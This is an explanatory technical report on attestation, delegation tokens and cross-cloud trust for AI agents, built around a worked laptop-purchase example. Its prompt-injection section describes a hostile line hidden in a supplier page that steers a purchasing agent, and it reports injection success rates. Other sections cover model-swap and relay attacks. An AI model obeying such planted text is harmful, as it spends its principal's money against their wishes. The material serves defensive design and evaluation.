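# Attested delegation and cross-cloud trust for AI agents

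## What attestation and delegation can each prove

An AI agent is software built around a large language model that works through a task in steps. It plans, calls an outside tool, reads the result, and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt to a model. Organizations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write production code. More and more of that work passes through other agents and services on someone else's machines.

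Two families of techniques help a service decide whether to honor such a request. Remote attestation lets a distant machine show, through signatures rooted in its processor, what hardware it runs on and what software it has loaded. Delegation credentials, mostly tokens from the OAuth family of standards, show that a person or organization (the principal) gave the agent some authority. A service can verify both and still carry out an action that the principal never wanted.

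How much this matters depends on who runs the machines. A company that governs every agent in a system can inspect them all and switch any of them off. Reid and colleagues contrast that case with shared environments, where several organizations have agreed on rules, and with the open internet, where no central authority exists. From the first case to the third, the deploying organization has less direct control and has to rely more on evidence from outside parties.

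### A purchase across three clouds

Suppose a buyer tells an agent to purchase 40 laptops from approved suppliers for at most 50,000 euros. This main agent runs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It gets prices from a price-comparison agent in Google Cloud and pays through a tool server in Amazon's AWS. A tool server is a service that offers functions to agents.

AWS receives a network message containing an amount and a payee. The payment server's operator would like to know five things about that message: which code sent it, what hardware that code runs on, whose authority it acts under, what limits apply, and whether this payment is what the buyer wanted.

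### How remote attestation works

Attestation relies on the trusted execution environment (TEE), a feature of modern processors that uses hardware to isolate some memory and execution from everything else on the machine. Whoever controls a cloud's hypervisor, the software that runs its virtual machines, can ordinarily read the memory of a customer's program, but a TEE prevents this.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing hardware for agents, groups the main designs by what they isolate. Intel SGX isolates selected parts of an application. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential VM. This suits existing agent software better but requires trusting more code inside the protected area. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processor, where large models run. The survey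 also cites 2025 polling by the research firm IDC in which 18% of organizations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it.

Isolation is not much use to a distant party who can't verify it. The common vocabulary for checking it remotely comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, January 2023), usually cited as RFC 9334, defines three main roles. The attester is the machine being examined, the verifier appraises what the attester presents, and the relying party uses the verifier's finding to make a decision. Two more roles supply the verifier with background. An endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the hardware's ability to measure and sign. A reference value provider states which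 measurements to expect.

In the laptop purchase, the attester is the confidential VM that holds the main agent, and the relying party is the payment server. One version of the exchange uses a nonce, a random number that nobody can predict, and goes like this:

1. The payment server asks the verifier for a nonce and passes it to the agent's VM.
2. Protected hardware and firmware beneath the agent gather the measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of the software as it loaded. They add the nonce and sign everything with a key that the agent's own software cannot reach. The signed report is the evidence.
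3. The payment server forwards the evidence to the verifier without interpreting it.
4. The verifier traces the signature back to a manufacturer's key that it already accepts (a trust anchor), checks that the nonce is the one it issued, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
5. The verifier signs an attestation result, which can be a bare yes or no or a longer list of findings.
6. The payment server checks the verifier's signature, applies its own policy to the result, and honors the request, refuses it, or grants reduced access.

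Attestation depends mostly on the isolation in step 2, because an agent that could reach the signing key could sign any description of itself. Measurement normally proceeds in layers: read-only firmware measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can then measure an application. The evidence covers only what was measured, and for an agent, it is not obvious whether the measurements should include the model, the prompt and the tools as well as the container they run in.

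The nonce prevents replay. Without it or a trustworthy timestamp, a machine that was sound last month could keep presenting last month's report. But the nonce proves only that the signature is recent. The signed measurements may date from when the machine booted, possibly weeks earlier, and Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that the machine's state can change right after it signs.

These six steps follow the background-check model, named after the way an employer contacts an applicant's former employers. In the passport model, the attester first gets a signed result from the verifier and then presents it to any number of relying parties. The passport model would probably suit an agent that calls a dozen tool servers in an afternoon, since one appraisal serves all of them, though each server then bases its decision on an older result.

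The passport model also requires every relying party to be able to read the verifier's results, and the standards for this are unfinished. In 2025 the IETF published the Entity Attestation Token, a general format for attestation claims. Two specifications for the verifier's results were still drafts in May 2026, going by the references in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026).

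A positive result lets the payment server conclude that a genuine chip reported software matching somebody's list. Birkholz and colleagues write of machines in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and whoever wrote the list and the policy decides what counts as good. They also warn against treating a machine in a good state as an authorized one. A company may want to allow only the laptops it owns onto its network, not every laptop of that make in a good state. Similarly, thousands of customers might run identical, correctly measured copies of one purchasing agent, but only one of them works for this buyer.

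### Two meanings of "attestation"

Writers on agent security use "attestation" for two different things. One is the procedure above, where the claim rests on a hardware measurement. The other is a signed statement by a person or organization that an agent has a certain capability, passed a certain test or may do certain work.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy of identity governance for AI systems, recommends hardware attestation for agents but adds that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern it. It calls the missing part "capability attestation" and cites a proposal by Huang and colleagues to store an agent's governance attributes as cryptographically signed assertions that other systems can check when they interact with the agent.

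A verifier can check who signed such an assertion and that nobody has altered it since. Its truth depends on the signer's honesty and care, and on whether the agent has changed since the signing. Suppose the price-comparison agent presents a certificate from its developer stating that the agent ranks offers impartially. The payment server can confirm that the developer signed the certificate, but no chip has measured whether the agent is impartial.

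Hardware attestation and capability certificates both rely on a signature, but the signers vouch for different things. In hardware attestation, the manufacturer endorses the chip, vouching once for the device's ability to measure software. The device can then report on whatever software anyone loads, including software the manufacturer has never seen. The issuer of a capability certificate vouches for the conclusion directly. The certificate can therefore cover matters that a hash can't express, such as competence or legal approval, but it gives a relying party nothing to check the conclusion against.

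### Tokens, workload identities and tool calls

A person can delegate access to software through OAuth, a family of standards that lets the software act at another service without the person's password. The buyer logs in and approves, an authorization server issues the agent an access token, and the agent includes the token in its requests. The token typically represents an approving party, a set of permitted operations (its scopes) and an expiry time.

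Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If an attacker copies the main agent's token out of a log file, the payment server cannot distinguish the attacker from the agent. Proof of possession fixes this by binding the token to a private key, which the holder must also prove it controls. It does not prove which program controls the key.

Scopes are also usually coarse. A natural scope is "may create payments", without details such as "40 laptops, approved suppliers, at most 50,000 euros". To carry such details, designers of payment protocols have created mandates, which are signed statements of what a principal has authorized. When the main agent brings in the price-comparison agent, it should pass on less authority than it holds, a rule called attenuation. The usual mechanism is token exchange, in which an agent trades its token for a narrower one.

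A workload identity names the running program instead of the person behind it. The most common open standard is SPIFFE, which gives each workload a name within a trust domain, such as "purchasing/main-agent" in the buyer's company, and a short-lived signed document that proves the name. The document can be either a token or a certificate with a matching private key. SPIFFE's maintainers recommend using certificates wherever possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can replay it.

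SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the reference software, in which a central server keeps a registry of names and the conditions for issuing each one. A workload identity is therefore only as trustworthy as those conditions. SPIFFE assumes that one workload cannot steal another's credentials, and leaves the strength of that isolation outside its scope. A TEE could provide the isolation, and a measurement could be one of the conditions, but the basic standard requires neither.

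The main agent reaches the payment server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared message format for connecting agents to tools. MCP has spread quickly, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 MCP servers in the directory for Claude models alone. In the sample call published with the July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the client sends a tool's name, the arguments for that tool, and the client's own name and version. Because the client supplies its own name, the name doesn't prove which client sent the call.

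MCP relies on OAuth for authorization, and the July release tightened several OAuth details, such as checking which authorization server issued a response. Neither the announced changes nor the August roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes hardware attestation. According to the roadmap, MCP authorization still assumes that a person approves access in a browser. The maintainers now want to use proof of possession, workload identities and token exchange to support agents that run in the cloud while their user is away.

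### Prompt injection, and whether the buyer wanted this

Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the agent follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. Databases once had a similar weakness, and engineers fixed it by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation. It receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next, which is why David C thinks a complete fix may never arrive.

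Suppose one approved supplier's product page contains a hidden line saying that a refurbished model meets every corporate requirement and that purchasing agents should rank it first. The price-comparison agent reads the page and recommends the model, and the main agent orders 40 of them at 1,249 euros each, for a total of 49,960 euros. The supplier is on the list and the token is valid. The attestation evidence is also clean, because the hidden line arrived as data after the hardware had measured the software, and it changed no code. A misunderstanding of what the buyer meant by "laptops" could produce the same order without an attacker.

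Estimates of how often injection works vary a good deal with the model and the attacker. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted hostile instructions in files, terminal output and other material that agents encounter during 40 realistic computing tasks. Across 19 models, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% for the most resistant model to 41.9% for the least. The models run from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.4, so the average does not describe current models.

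The newest models do better against known attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public contest among human attackers. But when the Google DeepMind researchers had a team of cooperating AI agents search for new injections, even the most robust models they tested fell for some. They had switched off Gemini's protections outside the model itself, so a finished product might resist attacks better. The models also resisted less as the attacking agents became more capable.

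The mechanisms cover the payment server's five questions unevenly:

| Question | What answers it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Which code? | Remote attestation, by matching measurements to reference values. A workload identity gives a name, on its issuer's word. | Whether the code is any good, and what text it has read since loading |
| Which hardware? | Remote attestation, through the manufacturer's endorsement | Physical tampering and undiscovered flaws in the chip |
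| Whose authority? | An OAuth token or a chain of tokens | Which program is using the token |
| Which limits? | Scopes and expiry times; mandates for finer terms | Whether an action inside the limits is a sensible one |
| Is this what the buyer wanted? | Nothing directly. Tight limits and a confirmation by the buyer reduce the room for error. | Most of the question |

Limits do help against injection by capping the damage. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary, predictable code over attempts to filter hostile text, and passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's level. By that rule, the price-comparison agent should have no access to payments, because it reads suppliers' pages. The rule is harder to apply to the main agent, which must be able to make payments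 and, although it never opens a supplier's page, acts on a recommendation shaped by one.

### The four gaps

At the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco on 23 June 2026, Pawan Khandavilli, a senior product manager in Microsoft's Azure Confidential Computing group, argued that agents can authenticate themselves but cannot prove what actually ran (Khandavilli, 2026). The slides for *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (2026) list four gaps: attested agent identity, attestation in MCP, attested delegation chains, and cross-cloud trust. Microsoft sells the kind of hardware-protected computing that the talk recommends, so the list is worth checking against other sources.

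No standard ties an agent's workload identity to a TEE measurement. The main agent can prove its SPIFFE name and its VM can produce attestation evidence, but the payment server has no standard way to verify that both belong to the same running program. SPIFFE's documents are consistent with this, since they leave much to the deployer.

The slides criticize MCP for having nothing that binds a tool call to hardware attestation. The July specification did not change that, as the slides predicted. The gap affects both sides of the laptop purchase, since the main agent also has no standard way to check what code the payment server runs before sending it an order.

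A delegation chain is the ordered series of grants from the principal to the agent that finally acts. Token exchange can record that the buyer authorized the main agent and that the main agent authorized a helper. The slides call for hardware proof at each of these steps. Researchers who don't sell cloud services support this. Forough and colleagues at Imperial College London list attestation across chains of several agents among their open problems, and find no established framework that combines the existing pieces end to end.

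The first gap the laptop purchase runs into is cross-cloud trust. Azure, Google Cloud and AWS each offer isolation with attestation built for their own services, and the slides report no standard for carrying proof from one to another. The lack of a standard does not mean it is technically impossible. The survey *AI Identity* (2026) describes a research design, CrossGuard, in which Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP machines attest to each other without shared trust infrastructure.

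These four gaps are Khandavilli's selection, not a settled list. The published abstract of the same talk also lists four gaps, but it has measured policy and portable evidence where the slides have MCP and delegation chains. More attestation would fix all the gaps on both lists, but neither list includes the question of what the buyer wanted.

The slides contradict each other on whether attestation stops prompt injection. In one attack they discuss, the memo field of a bank transfer carried instructions to a bank's agent. The main deck claims that running a payment agent inside a TEE defeats this attack because the path by which context reaches the agent is "attested and sealed". An appendix slide for audience questions says that attestation does not stop a legitimate, attested agent from falling for a prompt injection. The appendix is right, because a sealed channel protects the memo from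 alteration on its way to the agent, but this memo was already hostile when it entered the channel.

The remedy on the appendix slide is a fixed policy, enforced inside the TEE, that even a tricked agent cannot exceed. For the laptop purchase, such a policy could block a 41st laptop, a payment of 50,001 euros or an unapproved supplier, but it would still allow the purchase of the 40 refurbished machines for 49,960 euros.

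## Measuring an agent: model, prompt and tools as well as the container

When the payment server verifies the main agent's VM and gets the expected hash, it has confirmed an image containing a program that runs the agent's loop, some libraries and a configuration file. These have very little effect on which laptops the agent buys. That choice depends on the language model, which the program may load at startup or call on someone else's servers, and on the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation. It also depends on the available tools, the agent's stored memory and what the buyer says. Any of these can be outside the image, where it can change without changing the hash.

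Stored memory matters because any text that reaches the model can redirect the agent's next steps. Forough and colleagues distinguish four kinds of agent memory: the model's current input, searchable document stores, records of past sessions, and the model's weights. Only the weights normally stay fixed while the agent works.

The parts also come from different suppliers, so no single party can vouch for all of them. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) gives the example of a company's compliance agent. Another firm supplies the model, and the company writes the control program and adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specializes the model for its work. A second agent fetches documents and consults a fraud-scoring service and a regulatory database.

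Checks on keys and certificates don't detect a change to one part of an agent. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested this in a simulated group of universities whose agents handle student records. They quietly replaced the model behind a registrar's agent with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Until they added a check on the model itself, their defenses stopped none of the attempts, because the agent's key and certificate were still valid and the substitute model did the agent's work.

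### Omega's layers

Omega, a system built by Bodea and colleagues, hashes an agent's parts separately and ties the hashes together in one report. It runs many agents inside a single confidential VM on an AMD SEV-SNP processor and uses an NVIDIA H100 for the model. Giving each agent its own confidential VM would be simpler, but each VM takes about 18 seconds to boot and AMD's hardware allows only about 500 per server.

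Sharing a VM could let agents tamper with whatever measures them. To prevent this, Omega uses privilege levels, an AMD feature that ranks the software inside one VM. A small trusted monitor has the highest level, followed by the platform software and the orchestrator, which starts agents and checks their requests. Agents and the model service run at the lowest level and cannot access the memory of software at higher levels.

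The measurements build up in this order:

1. The processor hashes the trusted monitor before the VM starts.
2. The monitor loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the platform software. Their hashes go into a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that keeps such records in ordinary computers. The boot continues only if the hashes match reference values stored in the monitor.
3. The platform checks the graphics processor's own attestation and opens an encrypted channel to it.
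4. When someone first uses an application, Omega fetches its code, model, adapters and policy from a registry, hashes each one, and keeps the hashes in protected memory.

Most of this stays the same between requests, so repeating it every time would be wasteful. Bodea and colleagues therefore split the procedure into a platform phase and a request phase, and call this differential attestation.

In the platform phase, which happens once, the user sends a nonce. Omega generates a key pair and gets a signed report from the processor that includes the nonce, a hash of the graphics processor's report, and a hash of the new public key. The user checks the report and the boot measurements, then completes a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a standard way for two parties to derive a shared secret over an open network. Because the signed report covers the public key, the user knows that they share the secret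 with the verified machine.

Each later request carries a fresh nonce and the user's policy, a set of rules on what the agent may do. Omega runs the agent, then hashes the input, the policy and the result. It combines these hashes with the stored hashes of the application's parts and returns them in a report with the answer. The report links the result to a specific input, model, set of adapters and pair of policies, on a platform the user has already checked. If the main agent ran on Omega, the buyer's company could confirm afterwards that the recommendation came from the approved model and that nobody had changed "40 laptops" to "400" before the agent read it.

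The system prompt has no separate entry in that report. In Bodea and colleagues' sample application, the prompt is a string in the agent's code, so the hash of the agent's image covers it. Correcting a typo in the prompt changes the hash, as does rewriting the whole program, and a verifier can't tell which happened.

Long-term memory isn't among the measured parts either. Omega encrypts each entry and stamps it with a counter, which exposes any attempt by the cloud operator to edit an entry or restore an old copy. A verifier can therefore tell that no outsider altered the memory, but not what it contains.

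### The proof, the timings and the untested part

Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol or proves that none exists. Their attacker controls the network and can read, change or drop any message, while any number of sessions run in parallel. For the request phase, they proved:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathrm{AttD}(U,r,d,c_G)\,@\,t_i \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Req}(r,c_{app})\,@\,t_j \\
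&\quad\Rightarrow\; \big(\exists\, t_k \prec t_i:\ \mathrm{Exe}(d,r,c_G,c_{app})\,@\,t_k\big) \;\wedge\; \big(\nexists\, t_k:\ K(r)\,@\,t_k \vee K(d)\,@\,t_k\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $U$ is the user, $r$ the request, $d$ the result and $c_G$ the platform's configuration. $c_{app}$ is the combination of application, model, data and policy that the request calls for. The left side holds when the user has verified a report and accepted $d$ as the answer to $r$. The right side holds when a genuine Omega instance in configuration $c_G$ had earlier computed $d$ from $r$ using exactly $c_{app}$, and the attacker never learned $r$ or $d$. A second theorem, for the platform phase, states that the user shares a secret only with a valid instance.

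This rules out replayed reports, swapped results and impostor platforms, provided that the processor and the graphics processor attest correctly, the registry that supplies the parts has a secure connection to Omega, and the model's other assumptions hold. Tamarin checked the protocol's two phases in separate models and did not check the code that implements them. The theorem does not cover whether $d$ is a good answer, so it would hold for the refurbished laptops too.

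Averaged over 100 runs, attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent, or 25.5 seconds in total. The split matters because Omega can cache the results and avoid repeating most of this work. The user's input and the output added about 200 milliseconds, a modest delay for a task that needs several calls to a language model.

Hashing has to read every weight, so larger models take longer to hash. The agents in the main performance tests used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. In those tests, Omega was on average 7% slower per step than ordinary VMs and 36% slower than containers, but Bodea and colleagues excluded measurement time from the comparison.

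A more serious limit is that Bodea and colleagues evaluated a prototype without the privilege levels or the trusted boot. They estimated from a separate microbenchmark that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time, which resolves most of the concern about speed. The security of the arrangement remains untested, because the prototype had no hardware barrier between the agents and the service that measures them.

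The design also assumes that a validated component behaves as its measurement implies, and it does not try to handle a component that an attacker compromises later. Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as the defense against backdoored models. It should detect a tampered copy of the model, but it would miss a backdoor in the provider's original weights because their hash would match the expected value.

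### A common format for the claims

A payment server in another cloud could make use of Omega's report only if its verifier had implemented Omega's protocol. The general format for attestation claims, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), would be a natural common language, but it has no fields for AI. Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose eleven general fields and two more for mobile networks. The general ones differ a good deal in what a verifier could do with them:

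| Claim | Contents | Basis for believing it |
|---|---|---|
| `ai-model-id` | A name for the model | A match with a known list or a statement by the provider |
| `ai-model-hash` | Hash of the weights and architecture | Measurement |
| `model-arch-digest` | Hash of the model's computational graph | Measurement |
| `input-policy-digest` | Hash of the rules on what the model may receive | Measurement of the rules; enforcement depends on the code |
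| `training-data-id` | The dataset used in training | The signer's word |
| `dp-epsilon` | How strongly training concealed individual records | The signer's word |
| `data-retention-policy` | How long the agent keeps data, such as "session" | The signer's word, unless measured code enforces it |
| `owner-id` | The principal | A link to some identity system |
| `capabilities` | High-level functions of the agent | The signer's word |
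| `allowed-apis` | The addresses the agent may call | The signer's word, unless measured code enforces it |
| `ai-sbom-ref` | A list of the software the agent depends on | Comparison with the measured software |

Messous and colleagues contrast their "measurable, cryptographically verifiable claims" with the abstract capabilities in an earlier, now expired IETF draft, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*. The contrast is only partly justified, because a machine can hash the weights it has loaded but can't tell from them which dataset the model was trained on. Several of these claims are therefore statements that someone vouches for, even when they are in the same token as a hardware measurement.

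Nesting is probably the most useful idea in the draft. An EAT can contain smaller tokens, so a platform's token can hold one for each agent, and an agent's token can hold one for each of its models. Each supplier may sign its own part. A lead verifier checks the outer signature against the chip manufacturer's key and passes the inner tokens to verifiers that have the other suppliers' keys. If any part fails, the lead verifier must reject the whole token unless its policy explicitly allows partial trust. Nesting suits the compliance agent above because its parts have no common owner.

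Messous and colleagues define no fields for prompts or tools in their draft, and mention them only as things that attestation could include in the future. The draft is an individual submission that no IETF working group had adopted, and its February 2026 version was set to expire on 27 August.

### Checks without a signature

Nguyen and Husain's system, ATI, does check the prompt. Before an agent's model runs, ATI compares the model, a web search tool and a SHA-256 hash of the system prompt with approved values. With this check on, ATI stopped 100% of attempts to replace the model, up from 0%, and 100% of attempts to replace the search tool, up from 81%. It also stopped every attempt to alter the system prompt, compared with 27% when the agents had no defenses.

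The perfect scores are nearly automatic, since comparing two different values will show a difference. The scores without the check are more informative, because they show how much depended on the models' own refusals. The agents' models usually refused when a poisoned search tool told them to leak data, but they mostly followed an altered system prompt. When the model itself was replaced, there was no instruction to refuse. The models tested included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and current models might refuse more often. Attestation made no difference to prompt injection, with 52% of attacks stopped either way, because the hostile text arrived in a record that the agent read and the system prompt never changed.

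Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their test system has little in common with remote attestation. The check runs in the same process as the agent and compares values directly, without producing a signed report that a remote party could verify. An organization uses it to check its own agent, not one calling from outside. The check also runs only once, when a request first enters the group. Under this arrangement, the buyer's company would check the main agent, but nobody would check the price-comparison agent that the main agent consults.

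The tool check compares the names of a module and a function, so an attacker who rewrote the function and kept its name would presumably pass. The model check must also be comparing labels rather than hashing weights, because it takes 0.2 microseconds and some of the tested models were closed, so Nguyen and Husain did not have their weights.

They also released a separate software package that goes further than the test system. A company's certificate authority writes the approved model, tool list and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. Every request then carries a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiving organization compares the report with the token. But the machine that hosts the agent produces this report, so an attacker who controls that machine can report the approved values while running something else. Preventing this requires hardware attestation, which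 the package lacks. The published attack results do not come from this package.

### When the model is behind an API

Many agents don't hold their model's weights. If the main agent calls a closed model through its provider's API, the attested VM contains only the code that sends the request. Attestation can show that this code requests a particular model by name at a particular address, and an ordinary encrypted web connection shows that the answer came from the provider's servers. Neither shows which weights produced the answer, so a verifier has to trust the provider about that. The provider could send some requests to a cheaper model or update the model behind the name without changing the agent's measurements.

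Messous and colleagues accept this in their draft. For a model behind an API, they suggest putting the model's name in the token and matching it to a signed statement from the provider. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft for putting agent identities into OAuth tokens, also has an optional field for the model. It forbids services from treating that field as independently verified when the company that runs an agent platform also vouches for its agents.

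Some methods can tie an answer to a model without trusting the provider's machines. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a given model produced a given output without revealing the weights, but according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, generating the proof slows the model down by several orders of magnitude. *AI Identity* describes a lighter protocol, SVIP, which derives an identifying signal from the model's internal state during computation. Only the provider can see that state, so a closed provider would have to take part.

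A more practical approach is for the provider to run the model in a TEE and attest it, which is usually called "private inference". *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains the usual arrangement. The provider publishes its serving code and the hashes of the built versions. The client checks the hardware's signed report before sending an encrypted prompt, and auditors can later use public logs to see which code ran on a given day.

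In November 2026 the offers came mainly from smaller companies. Miller names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice as providers that advertise TEEs. Cohere, which sells its own models to businesses, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the company plans to publish the full serving software for auditors. OpenAI was testing private inference in November. Anthropic had published a design paper with the security firm Pattern Labs, but *OpenPcc* (2026) describes it as a high-level overview with nothing to deploy.

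Apple, Google and Meta all have private AI clouds in production, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, but some are harder to check than others. *OpenPcc* finds Google's privacy claims hard to verify because the company has published neither the source code nor a binary to inspect.

Hardware may be slowing the largest providers down. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that Anthropic serves its models from Amazon's, Google's and NVIDIA's chips, and that Google's did not yet support confidential computing in spring 2026. A customer who needs attestation now can rent a confidential VM with a protected graphics processor from Google Cloud or another provider, run an open-weight model on it, and hash the weights directly.

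A correct hash from an attested provider can still be misleading. *Is private inference real yet?*, a May 2026 assessment, found that every Phala model offered through the service RedPill started from a development image whose startup script gave the operator a remote login. The script was part of the measured image, so the attestation was accurate and a client's check would pass, and only someone who read the script would have noticed the login.

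Private inference mainly controls who can read the prompt. To show which model replied, the measurement has to include the weights. A hash of secret weights tells a customer little at first, because the customer cannot inspect them, but it would at least show that today's model is the same as yesterday's, or the same as one that an outside evaluator tested.

A draft filed with the IETF would give each attested answer a receipt containing the measurements and a reference to the hardware evidence. It covers only Amazon's Nitro enclaves and Intel TDX. An agent that makes thirty model calls to buy some laptops would also need to link its receipts, and the draft provides no way to do so.

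### An identity that survives updates

Suppose the buyer's company adds a line to the main agent's system prompt telling it to prefer suppliers that deliver within two days. If the agent's identity is a hash of all its parts, the hash changes, and the payment server refuses to pay until someone updates its list. If the identity is a name, such as the one SPIFFE provides, payments continue, but they would also continue if an attacker had rewritten the prompt.

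McGuinness's draft gives each running agent an identifier that stays the same for as long as it runs, even if its keys change, and records the model in a separate field. When the operator changes the agent's main model, whoever vouches for the agent must issue fresh evidence before the agent can get more tokens. The authorization server cannot detect a failure to do so, and tokens already issued still list the old model until they expire. Switching to other models for individual steps does not count as a change.

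That solves less of the laptop problem than it seems to. For privacy, McGuinness recommends that an identifier last for only one task or session. The whole agent platform shares the client identifier above it. Neither identifies "our purchasing agent, as we have revised it over the past year", which the payment server would need to recognize. The draft also has no fields for the prompt or memory, and it leaves tool permissions to other standards.

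Separate hashes for each part, as in Omega and the EAT draft, make updates easier because a new prompt need not change the model's entry. The payment server could then accept any prompt that the buyer's company has signed, without keeping a list of approved hashes. The same could work for adapters and tool lists. No standard yet defines these entries or who should sign each one, and the company's signature would still show only that it approved the prompt.

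Memory is harder to measure because a verifier compares a measurement with an expected value, and nobody can know in advance what the agent will store. The best substitute is probably a record showing that approved code wrote every entry and that nobody has altered the sequence since. Omega's encrypted entries and counters partly provide this. But approved code can still store a false claim from a supplier's web page, and the agent may act on it weeks later.

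## Tying attestation evidence to keys, connections and time

The main agent might request attestation from the payment server before sending it an order. Suppose it receives a report, signed by a genuine chip, in which every measurement matches the approved software. The report shows that such a machine exists somewhere, but not that it is the machine at the other end of the agent's connection, or that its software will still be sound when the payment goes through.

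### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Agents and tool servers normally communicate over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts web connections. In the opening exchange, called the handshake, the server shows that it holds the private key for a certificate issued to its hostname, and the two sides derive fresh encryption keys. This authenticates the server's name, but not its hardware or software.

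If attestation runs alongside TLS but isn't tied to it, an attacker can pass off another machine's evidence as their own. Suppose an attacker has copied the payment server's certificate key and diverts the agent's connection to an ordinary computer with no TEE. The agent sends a nonce, the attacker's computer forwards it to the real payment server, and the server returns a genuine report containing that nonce. The attacker hands this report to the agent, which accepts it and sends its order to the wrong machine. The nonce doesn't prevent this relay attack, because the report is fresh.

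The usual remedy is to include a hash of a public key in the signed report, as Omega does. Here the key is the payment server's TLS key, generated inside the TEE. The agent compares the hash with the public key on its own connection, so an attacker with a different key fails the comparison.

*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison mandatory. The framework is a public draft by the US research nonprofit MITRE and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. It also requires operators to disclose how they protect the TLS private key, since a key in the virtual machine's ordinary memory is easier to steal than one in separately isolated storage.

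A client often doesn't connect directly to the machine that does the work. A load balancer or API gateway ends the client's TLS connection and opens a second one to the server behind it, so the client sees the gateway's key and the comparison fails. Spina and colleagues think this affects most real deployments. The simplest fix is a load balancer that passes encrypted traffic through without decrypting it, but it can't filter requests or route them by URL. Some companies instead run a second encrypted channel inside the first in production, although there is no standard for it. An operator can also attest the gateway, but the client then has to trust it.

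TLS connections can also continue after their attestation evidence is out of date. A client that resumes an earlier session without a full handshake relies on the report it checked the first time. The MITRE draft suggests letting clients resume only within one attestation interval, or making them check again before they send data.

Changing every existing service to support this would be slow. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changing the application, its TLS library or its certificates. The evaluation used Hygon CSV, a Chinese confidential VM design.

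### During the handshake or after it

The IETF's SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) working group is trying to standardize attested TLS. Its participants disagree about whether a machine should send its evidence during the TLS handshake or after it. Sending evidence during the handshake lets the client refuse the connection before any application data flows. After the handshake, the two sides already share secrets unique to their connection, so the evidence can include a value derived from them.

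The case against the early option comes mainly from a formal analysis. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways to bind evidence during the handshake, including binding it to the client's nonces, the server's public key and several combinations. They used ProVerif, a protocol checker similar to Tamarin, to prove that all seven are vulnerable to relay attacks.

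The attacks require the TLS private key covered by the attestation evidence. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry for a flaw in the Cocos AI product, lists extracting that key as part of the attack. This is difficult because the key is supposed to stay inside the TEE, but Sardar and colleagues argue that ordinary software in the virtual machine usually generates the key, so a bug or poor randomness could expose it. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while signaling success, but acknowledge that it doesn't show that any particular attested TLS product can be broken.

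Spina and colleagues call binding attestation evidence to the server's public key "transitively sound", since only the holder of the private key can complete the handshake. That holds only while nobody else has the private key. Binding the evidence to a value from the finished session is stronger, because an attacker with a stolen key would have one session with the agent and another with the real server, and the values from the two sessions would differ.

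Vendors took the findings seriously. The Cocos AI flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 in March 2026. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium's code for early attestation was archived, and the matching IETF draft was withdrawn a day later. In September, Privasys, another vendor, moved two of its packages to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues count 14 published advisories, but that number somewhat overstates how widespread the problem is, because seven concern Privasys and three describe the same flaw in Cocos AI.

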